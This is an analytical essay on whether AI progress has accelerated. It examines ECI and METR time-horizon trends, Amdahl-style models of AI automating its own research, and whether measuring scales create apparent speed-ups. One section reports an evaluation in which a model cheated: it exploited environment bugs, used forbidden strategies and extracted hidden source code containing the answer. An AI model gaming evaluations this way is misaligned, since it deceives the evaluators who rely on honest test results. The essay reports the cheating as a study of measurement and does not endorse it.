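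The figure of 198 would mean almost six more doublings of the time horizon in 2027 and 2028, if five points still correspond to one doubling. The three versions' forecasts should begin to diverge well before then. Epoch AI puts the reasoning line at 170 on January 1, 2027, with a range of 166 to 176. Another new kind of model could make any of these figures wrong, and a jump like the one in 2024 would add about five points. None of the three versions includes a growth rate that keeps rising.

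## The view that acceleration builds up continuously

The rate of AI progress may instead keep rising gradually, with no single release marking the change. The most common explanation is that AI is taking over AI research one task at a time. Other explanations don't involve AI's role in research, and under one of them, time horizons would accelerate even if AI systems kept learning at a constant pace.

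### Automating research one task at a time

Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work in a research project and does it s times as fast as people did. The rest of the work takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. The work left to people limits the overall speedup, so automating half the project can at most double its speed, however fast the AI is.

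Converting this speed-up into ECI points requires an estimate of how much research contributes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year, and that each log unit of computing power is worth about 6.5 ECI points. Multiplying 6.5 by ln 3 gives about 7 points a year from better algorithms. The table assumes that s is 10 and that larger training runs and other inputs add another 7 points a year, unaffected by AI.

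| Share of research automated | Speed-up of research | ECI growth rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 14.0 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 14.7 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 16.0 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 19.7 |
| 75% | 3.08 | 28.5 |

These figures also assume that tasks are done one after another, that nobody has to check the AI's work, that researchers never wait for experiments to finish and that new ideas don't get harder to find. Dropping the last three assumptions would make the speed-up smaller.

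Each increase in automation adds more to the speed-up than the last. Going from 0% to 10% raises the speed-up by 0.10, but going from 65% to 75% raises it by 0.67. If automation advances at a steady pace, the growth rate therefore curves upward. But the curve is very flat at first. Automating the first quarter of all research adds only 2 points a year, which would be hard to see in a series whose individual scores are uncertain by several points.

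The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has started to track this process through coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Its simplest model, from August 2026, assumes that the part AI adds (uplift minus 1) doubles at a constant rate.

Amdahl's law shows how acceleration could build up continuously. If AI automates a fraction f of the work and does that share almost instantly, the speed-up minus 1 equals f/(1 − f), the ratio of automated to unautomated work. If f follows a logistic curve (an S-curve) that levels off at 100%, this ratio grows exactly exponentially. In the group's full model, the curve levels off above 100%, because the group expects AI to eventually do every coding task better than people. The ratio's doubling time then gets shorter as f approaches 100%.

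Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that coding uplift was 2 in August 2026 and that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. At that rate, uplift would take about 21 months to reach 20, his estimate of the level at which a company would rather lose its human coders than its AI. If the same trend held earlier, AI would have made coding only about 2% faster in April 2024, when Epoch AI's hinge bends. So AI's help with research can't explain the speed-up in 2024, although it could explain a later one.

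Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a guess. He considered evidence ranging from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low, to a survey in which Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4.

### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

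loop strength = (return to research) × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained per log unit of algorithmic efficiency)

The return to research is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because they estimate that both have roughly tripled each year. The last factor is the 6.5 from before. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, which requires each ECI point to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

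Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any uplift. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which puts the loop strength at about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. For a loop strength of 1, the engineers would have needed to become about 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

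A loop strength below 1 can still produce gradual acceleration. If a company hires more researchers, their discoveries improve its models, which lead to further discoveries, and so on. With a strength of 0.56, the total effect is about 2.3 times the direct effect (1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + ...). The growth rate would climb for a while and then settle at a higher level. With a strength above 1, the sum has no limit and the growth rate keeps rising.

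Cunningham and colleagues also believe that the loop is getting stronger. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But they say the loop could be held back by, among other things, shortages of good data and of computing power for experiments, and diminishing returns when AI optimizes algorithms on its own.

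Another possibility in their paper is a "growth spurt", which happens if AI can improve only some of the steps in training a model. Suppose two steps use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total efficiency rises by a factor of 1.82, and no further improvement to that step can push the factor past 2. The table has the same figure for 50%, but it gives the speed of research, while here the limit applies to efficiency itself. So progress accelerates for a time and then returns to its old rate, leaving a level shift that took months or years to complete.

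The spurts are most likely in work that is easy to check, such as making existing models run faster. Cunningham and colleagues also expect capabilities to accelerate first in easily checked fields, such as software and mathematics. If so, a series of coding scores should bend upward before an index that combines many fields does.

### Many small changes at different dates

An index can also seem to accelerate gradually when each of its benchmarks accelerates abruptly. Suppose an index averages 20 benchmarks, and progress on each one speeds up suddenly from 8 to 15 points a year. If these speedups are spread evenly over two years, the index's growth rate rises by 0.35 points a year about every five weeks. On a plot, the growth rate would appear to climb smoothly from 8 to 15 points a year.

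In general, if every benchmark speeds up by the same amount c from the same starting rate b, then

average growth rate = b + c × (share of benchmarks that have already sped up)

Fields do seem to speed up at different times, since WeirdML showed no acceleration when Epoch AI's other three measures did.

A frontier smooths much less than an average. Suppose five companies have equally good models and adopt a technique worth five points one after another, two months apart. The average across companies rises one point every two months. The frontier jumps five points when the first company adopts the technique and doesn't move when the other four do.

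The frontier can start growing faster even when no company has sped up. If one company gains 6 points a year and another, starting further behind, gains 14, the average of the two grows by a steady 10 points a year. The frontier grows by 6 points a year until the second company overtakes the first, and by 14 after that.

The ECI frontier averages over benchmarks and takes the maximum over models. Averaging smooths out changes that reach different fields at different times, but taking the maximum doesn't smooth out changes that reach different companies at different times. The frontier can therefore bend sharply even if the industry as a whole accelerates more gradually.

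### Running out of skills to learn

Kokotajlo argues that the time horizon should grow superexponentially even if AI does no research. An AI system that can do one-hour tasks but not one-day tasks must lack some skill that only the longer tasks require. He thinks people need many additional skills to go from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, but far fewer to go from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. If AI systems learn skills at a constant rate, later doublings of the time horizon should take less time.

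Suppose an AI system learns ten skills a year. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks requires six new skills, the next doubling requires five, the next four, and so on down to one. The first doubling then takes 7.2 months and the sixth only 1.2 months. After about 25 months the AI can do 64-hour tasks and has no more skills to learn, so it can do tasks of any length that people can do.

One objection is that skills come in degrees. An AI system could go from 50% of human ability to 60% and then 70% in dozens of skills at once, without ever completing the list. Kokotajlo accepts this but doesn't think it changes the argument much. The assumption that AI learns skills at a constant rate is harder to defend. Examples of month-long projects are much scarcer and far longer than examples of short tasks, so the last few skills may take the longest to learn.

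People also disagree about whether the horizon must eventually become infinite. If it measures the task length at which AI falls behind people, it becomes infinite once AI is better at tasks of every length. If it measures the longest task AI can do at all, it could grow from 10 years to 100 and then 1,000 without ever becoming infinite. The AI Futures Project has replied to the second point, saying that exponentials are generally more common but a superexponential is right for the METR trend.

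Chess shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a researcher had recorded how long a grandmaster needed to think about each move to beat the best computer. That time would have risen steadily for years and gone to infinity soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, even though the quality of computer chess didn't suddenly jump in those years.

If Kokotajlo is right, the time horizon will accelerate while the underlying rate of learning stays the same. His argument gives no reason to expect an acceleration in the ECI, which isn't based on task length. It also doesn't establish when the time horizon should start to accelerate. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, says that superexponential progress on the 50% horizon is already well under way. It describes software tasks in which an AI system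 can test its own work and keep trying until it succeeds. Mistakes rarely ruin a long task of this kind, so its length matters less.

### Curves that reach infinity

In the simplest superexponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed fraction r. If the first doubling takes time T, infinitely many doublings take a total of T/r, so the horizon becomes infinite after that time. Kokotajlo has suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last. Starting from a doubling time of seven months, the horizon would then become infinite after 70 months. If each took 20% less, it would become infinite after 35 months.

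This is the same curve as a power-law divergence, which physicists use for quantities that go to infinity at a critical point:

H = C / (t₀ − t)^q, where q = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − r))

Here t₀ is the date when the horizon H becomes infinite, and C sets the overall scale. As q increases, the curve becomes gentler and approaches an ordinary exponential. Kokotajlo's 10% corresponds to a q of 6.6.

An early attempt to fit this formula to METR's horizons, using models up to GPT-5, concentrated on values of q from 1 to 3:

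| q | Each doubling is shorter by | Date of infinite horizon in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | November 2025 |
| 2 | 29% | May 2026 |
| 3 | 21% | November 2026 |

Even with q = 1, the power law's error seemed to be a third of the exponential's. But this comparison, like Ge and colleagues', was unfair because the power law was fitted by minimizing errors in the horizon itself, and the exponential by minimizing errors in its logarithm. When another analyst fitted both to the horizon itself, the exponential had about half the error of the power law with q = 2. The original analyst accepted the correction.

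The fit had kept improving until q reached 40, which was an earlier warning sign. At that value each doubling takes only 1.7% less time than the last, so the best power law was almost an exponential. The November 2025 date has also proved wrong, since Claude Opus 4.5 came out that month with a horizon of 289 minutes.

The case for a curve is stronger if the horizon compares AI with people. In METR's data, human testers also succeed less often as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a human-relative horizon as the task length up to which an AI system succeeds more often than those testers. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours and a human-relative horizon of about 4.5 hours.

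METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates, with a starting level α and a slope β that is negative because success falls with length. Writing α_h and β_h for the human curve, the two curves cross where

log H = (α − α_h) / (β_h − β)

As the AI's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and H goes to infinity. A steady improvement in the AI's slope is enough to cause this.

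On this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon. A small-sample version of AIC gave 99% of the weight to a three-parameter hyperbola and 1% to a two-parameter exponential. One of the hyperbola's parameters is the date on which the horizon becomes infinite. For METR's own horizon, the exponential got 55%. The post includes the caveat that these weights depend heavily on which models are in the data, and its main comparison leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

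The result for Claude Opus 4.5 then seemed to strongly confirm the hyperbola. The model's slope was −0.40, close to the human testers' −0.38, and its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, had a horizon of 440 minutes.

However, METR doubts that its testers had enough incentive to finish long tasks. The testers' fitted success rate on 16-hour tasks was 22%. If well-motivated people would succeed at those tasks half the time, Opus 4.5's horizon drops to 36 minutes, slightly below the 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This measure can't provide much evidence about the shape of AI progress, because changing one assumption about people can reduce the estimate from 800,000 years to 36 minutes.

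### How much the forecasts depend on the curve

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) builds superexponential growth of the horizon into its forecasts of when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding. It treats this separately from the automation of research, which can bend the trend further upward. Slower growth in computing power, staff or data can bend it downward. The horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Doublings of the horizon therefore get easier as effective compute grows, regardless of the date.

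In January 2026, one of the time-horizon study's main authors replied in a note for METR. He agreed that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but wrote that there is little data on how strong it will be. Changing that parameter can move the forecast date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes an 8-parameter model as an alternative to AI Futures' 33-parameter one.

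In the simple curve, the forecast depends heavily on how much the doubling time shortens with each doubling. If the current doubling time is four months, the horizon takes 40 months to become 1,000 times longer, which is about ten doublings, with no shortening. It takes 26 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and 18 months if each is 20% shorter. Small differences in the recent trend therefore lead to large differences in the forecast, and the recent trend contains only a few doublings. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* concludes that the choice of curve depends mainly on what the forecaster already believed.

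By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had accepted that the disagreement over the superexponential was a serious weakness. Its forecasters now give most weight to coding uplift, where they still expect some superexponential growth but think it matters much less. Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates for a fully automated coder. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters chose many of the parameters by judgment and say they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

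### METR's shrinking doubling times

The figures that look most like a gradual acceleration come from METR (2026), which fitted an exponential to three overlapping periods. The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later. METR calculated each doubling time with both its older set of tasks and the one it introduced in January 2026. The last column shows what a single break would produce.

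| Period | Older tasks (days) | Newer tasks (days) | Single break in April 2024 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 | 195 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 116 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 88 |

The single-break column assumes a doubling time of 250 days before April 8, 2024, and 85 days after it, with evenly spaced releases and no noise. All three periods end in November 2025, so a later starting date leaves out more of the slow years and gives the fast ones more weight. If p is the share of the period that comes after the break, a least-squares line has the slope

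fitted growth rate = b + c × (3p² − 2p³)

where b is the growth rate before the break and c is the increase. The share p is 24% for the longest period, 56% for the middle one and 86% for the shortest. The line therefore picks up about 15%, 59% and 95% of the increase. The result for the middle period, 116 days, is shorter than METR's 131 but within its interval of 107 to 161.

A smoothly rising growth rate would also shorten the doubling time from one period to the next, because the later periods center on later dates, when growth is faster. The three figures are therefore evidence that growth sped up, but they can't show whether it did so gradually or abruptly. They also share most of their data, so they aren't three separate measurements.

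The choice of tasks affects the pattern too. When METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR also retested only 14 of the original 33 models, so the two columns don't cover the same set of systems. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are consistently too long or too short, the apparent acceleration in 2025 will be wrong.

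## The view that the acceleration may come from the measuring scale

Every method for finding acceleration compares growth at one level of ability with growth at another. This comparison only works if equal differences in score mean equal amounts of progress at both levels. Statisticians call a scale with this property an interval scale. Celsius is one, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 80 to 90. If the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon aren't interval scales, AI progress may have been steady, and the apparent speed-up in 2024 may have come from the units.

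### How a change of units changes the shape

Let y be the published score and z = g(y) the same score in other units, where g can be any smoothly increasing function. Both versions rank the models in the same order. Differentiating twice gives the acceleration in the new units:

z″ = g′(y) × y″ + g″(y) × (y′)²

The first term always has the same sign as the original acceleration, because g′ is positive. The second term depends on how g curves and can cancel or outweigh the first. Only a linear g, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, is sure to preserve the sign of the acceleration, because its second derivative is zero. Other changes of units can make a steady trend curve or remove a real acceleration.

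The break that Epoch AI fitted to the ECI, where growth rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, would disappear if each point above the break represented only 0.54 (8.3/15.5) as much capability as a point below it. Comparing familiar models helps to judge whether that is plausible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the published scale, two and a half times the distance between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. On the rescaled version, they would be about 11 points apart, only a third more than the older pair.

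People's impressions have already disagreed with the scale in this direction. Ho and colleagues found that GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a step of about 1.0 unit on their version of the scale, and GPT-3 to GPT-4 only about 0.6, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step feel smaller, or that the early scores are unreliable. But if the two steps were equal, a unit above GPT-4 would represent 0.62 times as much progress as a unit below it. GPT-4's score is close to the point where the hinge bends, so applying the same factor above the bend would leave a rise from 8.3 to only about 9.6 points a year. Impressions are poor evidence for any particular factor, but a correction large enough to remove most of the acceleration isn't absurd.

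The measuring scale can more easily account for a gradual acceleration than an abrupt one. It can produce an abrupt acceleration only if the amount of capability a point represents drops suddenly at the exact score the frontier had reached on the date of the break. For a gradual acceleration, points only need to represent slowly less capability as scores rise. Suppose a series starts at 120 points and grows at 4.5 points a year, with that rate rising by 3.5 points a year every year. The underlying growth in capability is steady if a point at 136 represents 0.39 times as much capability as a point at 120, and a point at 166 represents 0.24 times as much. The series alone cannot rule this out, because some rescaling will straighten any steadily rising curve.

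Ho and colleagues published a change of units themselves when they related their capability scores to METR's time horizons:

horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The result is in minutes. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and the frontier rises by 0.55 a year. A straight line through those values gives these horizons:

| Years after GPT-4 | Capability | Predicted horizon (minutes) | Minutes gained that year |
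|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 | – |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 | 25 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 218 | 189 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 1,657 | 1,439 |

Both columns describe the same imaginary models. Their capability rises by the same amount every year, while their horizon multiplies by 7.6 every year, doubling about every four months.

Analysts usually avoid the explosive version by taking logarithms, as Epoch AI does to put progress on an approximately linear scale. But they are then choosing the units partly because the trend looks straight in them, which doesn't establish that each doubling of the horizon is the same amount of progress.

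### Why two measures could share one distortion

Lewis (2026) argues in detail against both measures in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He accepts that the logarithm of the time horizon is better than the horizon itself. METR's estimates put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 290 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 720. If minutes measured capability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

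He attributes the exponential to the time people need for tasks, which seems to grow exponentially with difficulty. A model that improves steadily will therefore move on to tasks that take people exponentially longer. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code, but few people would conclude that the engineers were ten times as capable.

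But the logarithmic scale may itself have a kink. Roughly the shortest quarter of METR's tasks are single steps in software work, taken from a set called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), and most of the others are longer tasks from HCAST. A long task is often a chain of steps, which magnifies small differences in accuracy per step. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time is hard to tell apart from a 99% model on single steps, but it will complete 36% of 20-step tasks while the 99% model completes 82%.

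A steadily improving model could therefore gain slowly on SWAA and then faster on HCAST, which would make its horizon appear to accelerate. In METR's data, the trend gets steeper once models complete about 25% of the tasks, close to where the tasks switch from SWAA to HCAST. Lewis also reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its time horizon by about 25%, an odd result that suggests a mismatch between the sets. This happens because METR fits a single S-shaped curve to all the tasks. Removing the short failures makes that curve steeper, so it drops through 50% at a shorter task length.

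The ECI could have a similar kink because benchmark designers choose tests that separate current models. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began training models for those skills. Suppose models had improved by 8 points a year in general knowledge and 16 points a year in reasoning. An index that tested knowledge until 2024 and reasoning afterward would show the rate of progress doubling, even though models were improving at a constant rate in both skills.

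If both explanations are right, the ECI and the time horizon began rising faster in the same year because both came to rely on harder, longer problems as models improved. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

Lewis found some support for this in the ECI's benchmark slopes. On average, benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The ratio rises to about 2 if he removes a penalty in Epoch's fit that pulls slopes toward zero. WeirdML, which has a fairly shallow slope, showed no acceleration.

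He doesn't claim that this proves his case. The ECI estimates each benchmark's slope and is supposed to correct for it, so steeper slopes don't necessarily distort the scores. Most models in the data are also fairly recent, and a much easier or harder benchmark may have a shallow slope because those models score close to its maximum or minimum. WeirdML's steady trend may just reflect what companies have trained their models to do.

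A milder, more defensible version of the argument is that the acceleration was real in the skills the benchmarks test most heavily but may be smaller for AI capabilities in general. Epoch notes that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, easily checked fields that companies have deliberately worked on. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

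### Replies to the objection

Some readers who replied to Lewis largely agreed with him. One commenter on the essay wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures accepts the point. Another noted that temperature once had the same problem, because thermometers based on different materials agree only at the temperatures used to calibrate them. The ECI's two anchor models work in much the same way, so two versions of the index built on different curves would agree at 130 and 150 but could differ everywhere else.

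A third commenter asked what evidence would count against the objection and suggested three tests:

- refit the index with other curves in place of the sigmoid and check whether the acceleration survives;
- score each model only on benchmarks that are older than the model;
- allow a benchmark's slope to differ between models released before it and models released after it.

Lewis replied that he expected the acceleration to still appear with a different curve and to weaken only slightly with older benchmarks. He wouldn't take such results as confirmation, but he would take a failure as much stronger evidence against the acceleration. A result he already expects shouldn't change his mind much, but if a failure would count heavily against the acceleration, a pass has to count at least a little in its favor.

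He also suggested having people rate how much multi-step reasoning each benchmark requires, then checking whether the bend disappears after adjusting for those ratings. Even this might not settle the question, because reasoning could really account for a larger share of capability in the most capable models. In that case, an index that gives reasoning more weight at the top of the scale would be measuring capability correctly.

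### What Epoch's own tests cover

The paper by Ho and colleagues includes several robustness tests, but most concern the average growth rate or the level of the scores.

The most relevant version replaces the sigmoid with a clipped line, so a model's benchmark score rises in proportion to its capability but can't go below 0% or above 100%. The choice of curve changes how much improvement a given gain in score represents. With a sigmoid, going from 50% to 73% is the same improvement as going from 73% to 88%. With a clipped line, the second step is only about two-thirds as large as the first.

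The two versions fit about equally well. The clipped line has a slightly smaller mean squared error (0.0095 against 0.0098), while the sigmoid has a better AIC by 18 points, and Ho and colleagues conclude that they perform similarly when predicting data held back from the fit. That makes the overall framework seem robust, but it also means that the benchmark scores don't clearly show which set of distances is right. The paper doesn't report whether the April 2024 break remains with the clipped line. Lewis expects that swapping one curve for another would change little, because his main objection is to using the same curve for every benchmark, which both versions do.

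Ho and colleagues also repeated their analysis 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.64, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis, so the average rate doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But a straight line and a sharply bent one can have the same average rate, so the test is weak evidence about acceleration. Lewis's suspicion is also about the mix of old and new benchmarks, which random dropping leaves roughly unchanged.

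Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that companies tune their models to particular benchmarks. They compared scores based on benchmarks that at least one major AI company reports with scores based on benchmarks that none report. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year's progress, although at the average rate of 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth. Random splits of the benchmarks produced differences this large fairly often, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37.

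This is mildly reassuring about tuning, but a constant advantage of 0.12 wouldn't affect the growth rate; the advantage would have to grow over time to look like acceleration. The test used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so it can't compare the periods before and after the break. A benchmark that no company reports may also have been designed to separate the latest models.

Changing the benchmark that anchors the scale also made little difference. This is expected, because a new anchor mainly shifts and stretches the scale, and such a linear change can't create or remove acceleration.

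Only one of these checks measured the acceleration again. Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023 and found a 1.7-fold acceleration in mid-2024, compared with 1.95-fold in the main analysis. So the result doesn't depend on leaving out the early models, but both estimates use the same units.

The newer Bayesian version of Epoch AI's ECI has a similar limitation, because its uncertainty estimates are still calculated assuming the sigmoid is correct. Fitting the trend and the scores together could make the growth rate estimate reflect more of the uncertainty, but only for the curves the analyst includes.

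### When the evaluator's choices decide the score

A change of units moves every model with the same score by the same amount, but for the newest models, a single decision by the evaluators can also change one model's score enormously. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

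The time horizon depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months. METR had measured a horizon of about 17 hours for another model by April. If analysts use the lowest value, GPT-5.6 Sol is below the frontier and they might report a slowdown, but if they use the highest, the frontier rose 16-fold in less than three months. The latest point also strongly influences any fitted curve, so the choice of value could determine whether the whole series appears to bend upward.

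None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure could underestimate the model's ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable, which is why that interval is so wide. The amount of cheating may also depend on how METR words its instructions.

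METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It used OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but it can't help show whether the trend has changed, because it uses the trend as evidence.

The top of the ECI scale has a related weakness. Most models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, where the sigmoid is nearly flat and large differences in ability produce small differences in score. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. If it does, the first models to do well on them could get ECI scores that are too high, which would make recent progress look faster until more results came in.

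### Claims that don't depend on the units

Models keep the same ranking under any increasing transformation of the ECI, but their ranking can change with the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra, the leader on the overall index, did not lead on software engineering. Ho and colleagues point out that even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the scores.

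The dates on which models reach a given level also stay the same when the scale changes. The first model to match GPT-5 appears in the same month whether the scale is in points, logarithms or minutes. The delay between the first model to reach a level and the first freely available model to do so doesn't change either. An analyst can describe a level by what models at that level can do, without assuming anything about the distances between levels. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, for example, a version of GPT-5 mini with a score of 142 gets 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems but only 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

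Comparisons with people work the same way. Taking logarithms doesn't change whether a model succeeds more often than human testers on eight-hour tasks. But the result does depend on who the testers are and how hard they try.

None of these claims directly shows whether the frontier has accelerated. The frontier passes each level only once, so comparing its earlier and later speeds means comparing different parts of the scale. But two groups of models can pass through the same part. If one group takes a year to climb from 130 to 140 and a later group takes six months, the later group was faster whatever units the scale uses. Epoch's reasoning and older-style models barely allow this comparison, because the fitted line for the older models ends at about 136 and the line for reasoning models begins at about 137. Companies that started further behind would provide more overlap, although they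 could climb quickly by copying the leaders even if the frontier hadn't sped up.

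## Whether the data can tell a bend from a curve

Even if the ECI and the time horizon measure progress fairly, and progress did speed up, an abrupt change in 2024 and a gradual one over several years would have produced very similar scores. Two straight lines joined at a bend can follow a smooth curve so closely that two dozen frontier models with uncertain scores give little basis for choosing between the two shapes.

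### How well a hinge imitates a smooth curve

The simplest smooth acceleration is the parabola y = t². Let time t run from −1 to 1, with models released evenly throughout and scores free of error. The parabola is symmetric about t = 0, so the best-fitting straight line is flat, at a height of 1/3. The parabola differs from this line by t² − 1/3, which gives a mean squared error of 4/45.

Now let the line bend at date c by adding a multiple of max(0, t − c). Part of this new term is itself a straight line, so first subtract the line that fits it best. What remains has an average square of (1 − c²)³/48, and its average product with the parabola's miss is (1 − c²)²/24. In least squares, a new term lowers the average squared error by the square of that product divided by the term's own average square, which here comes to (1 − c²)/12. Dividing by the original 4/45 gives

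share of the squared error that the bend removes = (15/16) × (1 − c²)

| Position of the bend | Share removed |
|---|---|
| At the midpoint | 94% |
| A quarter of the way from the midpoint to either end | 88% |
| Halfway to either end | 70% |
| Three quarters of the way | 41% |

If the acceleration is smooth, the best-fitting bend is at the midpoint of the series, even though the trend doesn't change abruptly there. In a four-year series, a bend six months from the midpoint still removes 88% of a straight line's error, so a little noise can move the best-fitting date by many months. The 17-month interval around Epoch AI's breakpoint is about as wide as a smooth acceleration would produce.

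The best hinge leaves one sixteenth as much error as the straight line. The evidence for one fit over another grows with the number of models times the average squared difference between the two fits. Telling a bend from a curve therefore takes about 16 times as many models as telling a curve from a line. Epoch's 17 frontier models were barely enough to show that a straight line fits badly, so the harder comparison would need around 270 models over the same four years.

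A longer series helps much more than a denser one. If a series becomes L times as long and keeps curving at the same rate, the gap between the parabola and its best-fitting line grows by a factor of L², and the squared gap by L⁴. If releases stay as frequent, the number of models also grows by a factor of L, so the evidence grows by L⁵. A 16-fold gain therefore requires a series only 1.74 times as long. Epoch's four-year series would have to reach almost seven years, which it would do in late 2028.

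The bend's position offers another test. If progress is following a smooth curve, the best-fitting bend stays near the midpoint of the series, so it moves about six months later with every year of new data, whereas a real break stays at the same date. A parabola fitted to an exact hinge removes the same share of a straight line's error as a hinge fitted to a parabola. When a real break lies at the midpoint of a four-year series, the parabola leaves only 6% of that error. After two more years of data it leaves 17%, and after four more years 30%.

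The midpoint of Epoch's series is late November 2023, and the best-fitting bend came a little over four months later. This is close to where it would fall if the trend were a smooth curve, although the calculation assumes evenly spaced releases and frontier releases were unevenly spaced. At a drift of six months a year, the bend would need almost three years to move by the width of its current interval.

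### A smooth curve fitted to the ECI

In its analysis of the scores to December 2025, Epoch AI compared the hinge only with a straight line. A quadratic fitted to the same 17 published scores falls between the two:

| Shape | Parameters | Sum of squared errors | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 180 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Hinge | 4 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

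The quadratic's growth rate rises from 6 points a year in December 2021 to 16 in November 2025. The hinge fits better than the quadratic, with odds of about 3.4 to 1 on AIC and a little over 2 to 1 on BIC. Correcting AIC for the small sample lowers its odds to 1.6 to 1, or 1.2 to 1 if the size of the random error counts as a parameter.

These odds are too weak to settle much. One commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* recommended starting from subjective odds, such as 4 to 1, and updating them with the evidence. Someone who started at 4 to 1 in favor of a smooth curve would still slightly favor the curve after seeing the result that most favors a bend.

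The early scores also have a large influence. About 70% of the quadratic's squared error comes from the five models released before 2024, whose 90% intervals are all at least about 18 points wide. The best hinge with its bend at the midpoint differs from the parabola by t² − |t| + 1/6. This gap is largest at the two ends and at the bend, where it is 1/6. For a curve as strong as the one fitted to the ECI, telling the two apart would mean detecting a difference of at most about 0.9 points.

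A more direct check is whether the growth rate has kept rising since the supposed break. Epoch AI has published scores for the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. Those scores should lie on a straight line if progress sped up once, in 2024, and curve upward if it is still speeding up.

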